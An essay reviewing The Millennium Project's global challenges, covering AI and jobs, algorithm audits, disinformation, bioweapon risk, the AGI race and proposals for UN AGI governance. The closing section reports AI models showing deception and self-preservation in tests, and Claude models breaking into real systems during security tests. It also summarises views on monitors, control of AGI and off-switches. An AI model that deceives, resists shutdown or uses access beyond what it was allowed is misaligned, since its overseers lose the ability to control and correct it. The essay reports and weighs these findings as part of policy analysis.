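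Glenn also lists the sources of funding, with their average shares across countries. The largest, at 20%, is a reduction in tax havens. For the American scheme of 2025, that share would be about $1.3 trillion a year, or about $690 billion if the payment were cut to $10,000. The Millennium Project currently estimates that tax havens cost all the world's governments together $500 billion to $600 billion a year, which is less than either figure. The United States could rely more on other sources, but other countries would then have to get more than 20% from reducing tax havens to maintain the average.

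Carbon and pollution taxes supply another 11% of the cost, but in the same scenario the carbon taxes shrink to almost nothing as renewable energy succeeds. Licences and taxes on robots, the source most closely tied to automation, also provide 11%. Glenn expects growing income tax from the self-employed to help. The budget still depends mostly on prices falling a long way, which is the assumption with the least evidence.

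### The evidence so far

In *Future Despair*, world unemployment passes 15–20% in the early 2020s. The actual rate has been far lower. The International Labour Organization put it at about 5% in 2024, and in January 2026 expected it to stay just under that level. Glenn wrote the scenario as a warning, not a forecast. If structural unemployment is inevitable, it has not yet shown up in the world total.

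Effects on particular groups are easier to find. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older colleagues were largely unaffected. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects larger than about 1% on pay or hours. Both findings could be true if companies stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. Both studies measured the effects of chatbots from 2022 to 2025, before AI agents could finish tasks that take a person a day or more, so they are weak evidence about 2030.

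Trials of basic income mostly support Glenn's view that people would keep working. In a German trial that reported in 2025, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years and kept working about 40 hours a week on average. Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month. Recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job.

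None of these trials can show that a country could afford the payments, because the money came from outside the group that received it, while a national scheme has to tax many of the people it pays. The Marshall Islands began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter in late 2025, with money from a trust fund set up under an agreement with the United States. The payment is universal, but it is far too little to live on and is not funded by taxes on AI. A basic income that people could live on, paid for by new technology, looks very unlikely by 2030.

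### Why algorithms are not neutral

Challenge 15 is how to make ethical considerations a more routine part of global decisions. In 2017 Glenn and Florescu wrote that AI makes more and more decisions and that its algorithms "are not ethically neutral". They proposed audits to expose the ethical assumptions in software.

A well-known example is software that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The software's designers had it predict each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores, even though it didn't use race as an input. The ethical assumption was that cost measures need, and the researchers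 found it by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were.

By early 2023, The Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 15* had become more hopeful. It included a new passage on the standards that IEEE (a professional association of engineers) and ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) were developing for auditing the values in AI. The project reasoned that AI might "increase ethical decisionmaking" because these bodies and others were discussing the best values for it.

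The Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 15*, updated in 2026, now describes international bodies, newly including UNESCO, as identifying and defining the best "universal" values, which it previously described as under discussion. The page also adds AI to global warming and the pandemic as reasons to improve global governance. Its proposed action has changed from "create" audit procedures to "use" them, as if the procedures now existed.

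Under IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard, a bank that builds a lending tool would describe how people will use it, ask the people it affects which values are at stake, and rank those values. It would then turn them into requirements that engineers can check, such as an understandable reason for every refusal, and record how each one shaped the design. Because the bank does the ranking, one bank could put privacy first and another equal access to credit, and both could follow the standard correctly.

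A good argument supports the project's hope. An auditor can run the same application through lending software 1,000 times in an afternoon, changing only the applicant's sex, but nobody can test a loan officer that way. Auditing software can therefore reveal unfairness that would stay hidden in a person. It can't determine what counts as fair, partly for mathematical reasons.

Suppose a lending tool marks some applicants as high-risk. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. The tool marks 80% of the future defaulters in each group, which is 40 people in A and 16 in B. Suppose also that 80% of the people it marks in each group would default. It must then have marked 10 people in A and four in B who would repay. Since 50 people in A and 80 in B would repay, the tool wrongly marks 20% of them in A and only 5% in B. It could make those rates equal by wrongly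 marking 16 people in B, but then only half of the people it marks there would default.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that no adjustment removes this conflict when the groups default at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. An auditor can report which kind of fairness the bank chose, which is all that Challenge 15's proposed action requires. People can still disagree about whether the bank chose well, and agreement among international bodies that AI should be "fair" won't settle that.

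Audits also have to be carried out. Since 2023, New York City has required them for some of the software employers use to choose staff. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found that only 18 had published an audit. The law lets employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, so the other 373 weren't necessarily breaking it.

### Ethical judgments made in advance

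Glenn and Florescu saw that an audit can only happen after a system is built, and asked whether it was time to invent "anticipatory ethical systems". The idea is to build a collection of judgments about events that haven't happened yet, similar to the earlier rulings that judges can look up. One of their examples is whether governments should give up citizens' privacy to stop individuals from making weapons of mass destruction. The current page still presents the idea as a question, and the list of actions includes no step towards it.

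The work study contains a judgment of this kind. In two of Glenn's scenarios, the US Supreme Court rules that any AI mature enough to demand its rights automatically gets them, including rights over its inventions, and must then pay tax on its income. Anyone can now get a chatbot to demand its rights eloquently in seconds, so the demand alone proves very little, though it may have looked like a high bar in 2017. Finding this flaw in a scenario does no harm, whereas a real ruling would have set a precedent. This is a decent argument for anticipatory ethics, provided that people keep revising the judgments as the technology changes.

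The Millennium Project gives four conditions for counting Challenge 15 as seriously addressed. Corruption must fall by half from the World Bank's 2006 estimates, businesses everywhere must follow ethical standards and undergo regular audits, essentially all students must study ethics, and people must generally accept that global ethics transcends religion and nationality. None of these conditions measures AI, although the first paragraph of the Challenge 15 page is mostly about it. The project could extend the audit condition to AI by adding a figure such as the share of governments' automated decision systems with a published independent audit.

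## How does the framework connect AI to security and long-range decisions?

The kind of audit Challenge 15 proposes can uncover unintended harm. Challenge 10, on ethnic conflict, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, is partly about people who use AI to do harm deliberately and governments that race to build it. Challenge 5, on foresight, presents AI more favorably, as an aid to leaders who need to look further ahead.

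In 2017 Glenn and Florescu proposed 16 actions under Challenge 10, none of which mentioned AI. The mid-2026 online version of the Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 10* lists 31 actions, four of which mention AI: a UN convention on AI with an agency to manage the AGI arms race, a treaty on autonomous weapons, a definition of security that includes advanced AI, and the use of AI to help people calm conflicts. Elsewhere the project mostly added AI to existing warnings. For example, "Fake news via bots, videos" became "Fake news via millions of bots, AI deepfake videos".

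### Information warfare

The Millennium Project uses "information warfare" to mean manipulating information that people trust so that they decide against their own interest. Cyber warfare, by contrast, attacks computers. For example, a foreign power that wants a coastal town to vote against a naval base could use cyber warfare to break into the voting machines. Or it could use information warfare, running 5,000 fake accounts of worried fishermen and circulating a fake video of the mayor taking a bribe. The machines would then count every vote correctly, but the town would still vote the way the foreign power wants. AI makes such a campaign easier to run, because one program can write 5,000 different complaints and argue with anyone who replies.

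The Millennium Project doubts that finding and deleting false material will be enough. It proposes building a database of past disinformation attacks, using software to forecast new ones from it, and acting before they begin. In the coastal town, the software might detect that earlier campaigns started with new accounts joining fishing groups six weeks before a vote. The council could then publish the base's real effects on fishing before false claims about them spread.

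Even a good detector flags many real people when most accounts are genuine. On a platform with 10 million accounts, of which 100,000 are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real people would flag 90,000 fakes and 198,000 real people. If the council only publishes facts, those people lose nothing. But The Millennium Project also writes of using forecasts to "preempt the actions", and a government that did this by closing accounts would silence about twice as many people as bots. The page also proposes that social media users attach their national identification number to their accounts, which would stop many bots but would also expose dissidents in the authoritarian countries that Challenge 4 is meant to help.

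### Weapons of mass destruction in one person's hands

Glenn and Florescu feared in 2017 that a lone terrorist might one day build a weapon of mass destruction, and by 2024 the Millennium Project had added AI to the reasons for this fear. The project suggests three remedies: technical surveillance by governments, better use of cognitive science in schools and public health to reduce mental illness, and programmes that help families and communities raise healthier people. The last two are worthwhile anyway, but to protect against such weapons they would have to work on practically everyone, because one person they failed to reach could carry out an attack.

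Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives this fear some support, though less than the most alarming accounts suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to perform tasks resembling steps in producing a virus, in a real laboratory, with or without help from AI models. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. Written advice apparently didn't replace practice in handling cells and liquids, which is a manual skill.

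Those models are now more than a year old. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the AI company Anthropic treated that model as having reached the company's risk threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. So the project's word "eventually" still seems right for one person acting alone, but that point may come sooner than it seemed in 2024. The project's three remedies leave out the most direct ones, which are safeguards inside the AI models and checks on who orders dangerous DNA. Challenge 10 does propose controls on the equipment for making bioweapons.

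### The race for AGI

The Millennium Project writes that the nuclear arms race is "in important ways being replaced" by a race for AGI and quantum computing. The competitors are the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Russia and several corporations. The project fears that they will cut corners on safety.

Two careful companies might each want to spend a year on safety tests, but whichever skips them will launch first and take most of the market. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so both could end up skipping the tests, even though both would prefer that everyone tested. A treaty with inspections could help by letting each company know that the other was testing too. Stuart Russell argues that winning is worth nothing if the winner's system is unsafe for everyone. That argument removes the incentive to race only for companies that believe the danger is large.

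The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear arms expired in February 2026, so the world now has a nuclear arms race as well as an AI race, and it is too strong to say that the second has "replaced" the first.

The best-known model for a response is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology chief at the UN Secretariat, explained to the project why AI would be harder to inspect. Nuclear work needs rare materials and special equipment, while AI researchers publish their methods and many people can get the hardware. Diplomats in the nuclear talks also understood what a bomb was, but nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years. The Millennium Project (2023) called an IAEA-like body easy to understand but probably "too static to manage AGI".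 It therefore favours continuous auditing by software inside each AGI, because a system that rewrites itself may no longer match its last inspection report.

### AI as an aid to foresight

The Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 5* says that AI, simulations, big data and collective intelligence systems are improving foresight, but that decision-makers rarely have the training to use them. The Millennium Project's older *Challenge 5*, from about 2017, was bolder, predicting that AI would increasingly make the day-to-day decisions for managing civilisation, and that personal assistants and similar tools would turn people into "augmented genius decisionmakers".

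The current page proposes 21 actions, and none of them mentions AI. Most are about institutions. The project wants every parliament to have a permanent Committee for the Future, as Finland has had since 1993, and every head of government to have a foresight unit. At the UN it supports five proposals that the Secretary-General made in 2021:

- a Summit of the Future, which took place in 2024
- a Futures Lab
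- regular reports on foresight and global risks
- an envoy for future generations
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised colonial territories, as a foresight body

Together these could help answer questions such as whether AI agents should run a national electricity grid. The foresight unit could ask a network of futurists for a quick Real-Time Delphi, the minister would have to add a section on future effects to the proposal, and the parliamentary committee could test the plan against a cyberattack or a failed software update. The older text set a target of 50 countries with such committees. Representatives of 70 parliaments attended a summit on the idea in Uruguay, which is much easier than setting up a committee.

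The 2024 summary suggests that civilisation is getting too complex to manage without AI. If so, governments need AI for long-range decisions, the hardest of which is what to do about AI.

The case for using AI as a forecaster has become much stronger since 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the spring of 2025. But this evidence covers only short-range questions, about events from May to August 2026, which organisers could score within months. Challenge 5 concerns long-range questions, such as how a licensing law will affect superintelligence in 2050, and nobody can quickly score forecasts on those.

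Another problem is that an AI's advice may not be independent. If a parliament asks an AI whether AI needs stricter rules, it is consulting a product whose maker would have to obey them. The project partly addresses this by proposing that narrow AI monitor general AI. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, which Glenn submitted to the UN, includes a hopeful scenario in which the overseer is itself an AGI, because nothing else can keep up with other AGIs. People would then have to trust one AGI to control the rest. Governments could reduce this risk by relying on AI most for questions whose answers they can soon check, and least for questions about its own safety.

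### The views of 55 experts

The project tries to answer that question mainly through two studies that fed into version 20.0. For the first, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a steering committee wrote 22 questions on how AGI might emerge, which values it should have, and how to govern and control it. Fifty-five experts and public figures in the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia answered whichever questions they chose.

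Contributors disagreed widely about how to regulate AI. Irakli Beridze, who heads a UN centre on AI and robotics, wanted a treaty negotiated at the UN with companies taking part, as the chemical industry did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russell thought a body like the IAEA would be a start, and that computer chips should eventually run only code that has a safety certificate. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI network SingularityNET, expected countries to sign treaties "and just not obey them". Another developer wanted no regulation, while an anonymous contributor retired from the OECD wondered whether humanity might have to destroy almost all its computers.

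This range of views is the study's main value. The study cannot show how common each view is, because the organisers chose the participants and took no vote. Some of the 55 did not take part in person. The views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for example, came from YouTube and the company's blog. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, and the Dubai Future Foundation helped to pay for the study. The Millennium Project's press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), listed as a "key finding" that enforcement might require military capabilities, but this was an opinion someone had offered, which the study had no way to test.

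### The ratings in the second study

The second study asked a larger panel about possible rules through a Real-Time Delphi that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The 2024 summary says that 299 people assessed 40 possible regulations and related issues. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question, so "299" looks like a misprint. The Millennium Project's web page *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* now says that 335 people took part in the assessment, which must include about 100 who answered no questions.

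Participants rated each rule from 0 to 10, and the report gives the share who chose 9 or 10. The highest were:

- an AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention (75%)
- an AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person (74%)
- unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI (73%)
- people and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules (70%)

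The measures most central to Glenn's plans scored lower: 57% for compliance with a UN convention, 39% for national licensing, and 29% for continuous auditing through embedded software. These figures do not show opposition, because a panellist who gave a rating of 8 counts the same as one who gave 0. They suggest that the panel was more certain about what an AGI should be prevented from doing than about who should prevent it.

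The results for the five governance models support the same conclusion. The table shows how many people rated each model's effectiveness high or very high.

| Governance model | High or very high | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies and others, working with narrow AI systems | 90 of 179 | 50% |
| UN AGI agency, with some tasks for other UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 85 of 184 | 46% |
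| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 84 of 187 | 45% |
| Most powerful AI chips in internationally supervised centres | 75 of 180 | 42% |
| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 78 of 190 | 41% |

The top option's 51% in the report is the sum of two rounded percentages. The panel rated a UN agency and an AGI that nobody owns nearly equally, although the two ideas are almost opposites. The study therefore gives fairly good support for some governance but very little for a UN agency in particular.

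Panelists also raised practical problems with the popular rules. Turning off an AGI that runs hospital equipment could kill people, and an attacker could use the off-switch as a weapon. Several people asked what would count as proof that an AGI shares human values. One panelist pointed out that Asimov's laws of robotics, which 60% rated 9 or 10, are a plot device, and that Asimov wrote stories about their failures.

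The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) invited anyone who studied the subject, and the project's Nodes recruited many of the participants. Glenn also posted the invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worry about advanced AI. Of the participants who gave their gender, 76% were men. As with the project's other panels, the survey results represent only this group's opinions.

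### From the studies to the UN

The studies led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to invite Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The council consists of former presidents of the Assembly, as the futurist David Wood explained in *Governance of the transition to AGI* on the blog dw2 (2025). It has contacts and prestige but cannot make commitments for any government. The panel's members, who included Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, served in a personal capacity.

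The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* announced the panel's report in May 2025. The panel asked for a special session of the General Assembly, an observatory to give early warnings, a certification system and a framework convention. It also asked for a feasibility study on an AGI agency, a more modest request than the body with enforcement powers in Challenge 14. Some of the press exaggerated the report's status. NDTV's headline, *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, presented the panel's advice as the UN's own warning.

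Glenn then published the two studies as a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), and added the work study's most optimistic scenario. The publisher advertises the thinking of "300 AGI experts", although the project deliberately recruited diplomats, lawyers and philosophers for the second panel. In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn (2025) reports that the former presidents discussed the panel's report at a dinner for the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. Campaigners also sent an open letter through the Club of Rome, a think tank, asking for the special session.

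Glenn's statements became more urgent in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a May briefing for the council, divides AGI into three stages. In the first, which some people say is already here, AGI matches or surpasses people on many kinds of mental task. In the second, which could follow in two to five years, it rewrites its own code. The third is the transition to superintelligence. *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (The Millennium Project, 2026), a summary of a July interview, reports that Glenn sees early signs of superintelligence and "quiet moves" towards a US-China agreement. In August, The Millennium Project (2026) released a report that combines the earlier studies with five scenarios to 2035, ranging from success to failure.

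### What the UN and governments have done

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* (United Nations, 2025) called this a significant step. The panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report shortly before the first dialogue, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

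This is less than Glenn wanted. In a message Glenn quoted in the May briefing, Bengio regretted that the scientific panel had no working group on AGI. He wrote that members worried more about present harms, inequality and the environment, and that both ordinary academics and people with industry ties resisted considering hypothetical dangers. A year after the report had recommended the special session, Glenn was still asking countries to request it.

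Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments at a UN conference also agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, one of the actions in Challenge 10, but did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

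The major powers are taking different approaches to governing AI. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. In the United States, President Trump set up an AI task force, then told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but neither the United States nor China did.

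### Objections to a binding treaty

Critics say that a treaty would arrive too late. Glenn originally replied, in the submission to the UN, that this is the reason to start early, since a treaty might take 10 or 20 years and AGI might be 10 or 20 years away. Glenn now expects self-rewriting AGI between 2028 and 2031. On that estimate, a ten-year treaty process that began in 2026 would end too late, in 2036. Some newer suggestions would be faster, including a model licensing law that many parliaments could copy and an agreement between the two leading countries.

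Others doubt that anyone could enforce a treaty. Participants in the second study pointed out that the UN had failed to stop nuclear proliferation or the use of land mines. The Millennium Project replies that the shared danger makes some global governance necessary, with national governments enforcing it through licences and audits. That doesn't show that enforcement is possible, and the details so far are thin. In one of Glenn's scenarios, a treaty authorises Interpol to freeze a dangerous AGI immediately, but Interpol mostly passes information between national police forces and has no officers who could raid a data centre. Inspectors would have a better chance with the huge computing centres that train the most powerful models, because those centres are hard to hide, but they would struggle once someone had copied a finished model.

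Rivalry between the United States and China may be a bigger obstacle to an agreement on AGI than enforcement. Glenn and Bengio both respond that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear treaties during the Cold War. This shows that enemies can make such deals when each fears the other's weapons. But both sides had seen what a nuclear bomb does to a city, and leaders who see AGI mainly as a prize have less reason to compromise.

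Some scientists on the UN panel object that loss of control is hypothetical. Glenn replies that current models have already shown deception and self-preservation in tests. There is now also evidence from outside the laboratory. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four security tests in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. A faulty set-up had given the models internet access, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. The incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as hypothetical, but they fall far short of an AGI that nobody can switch off.
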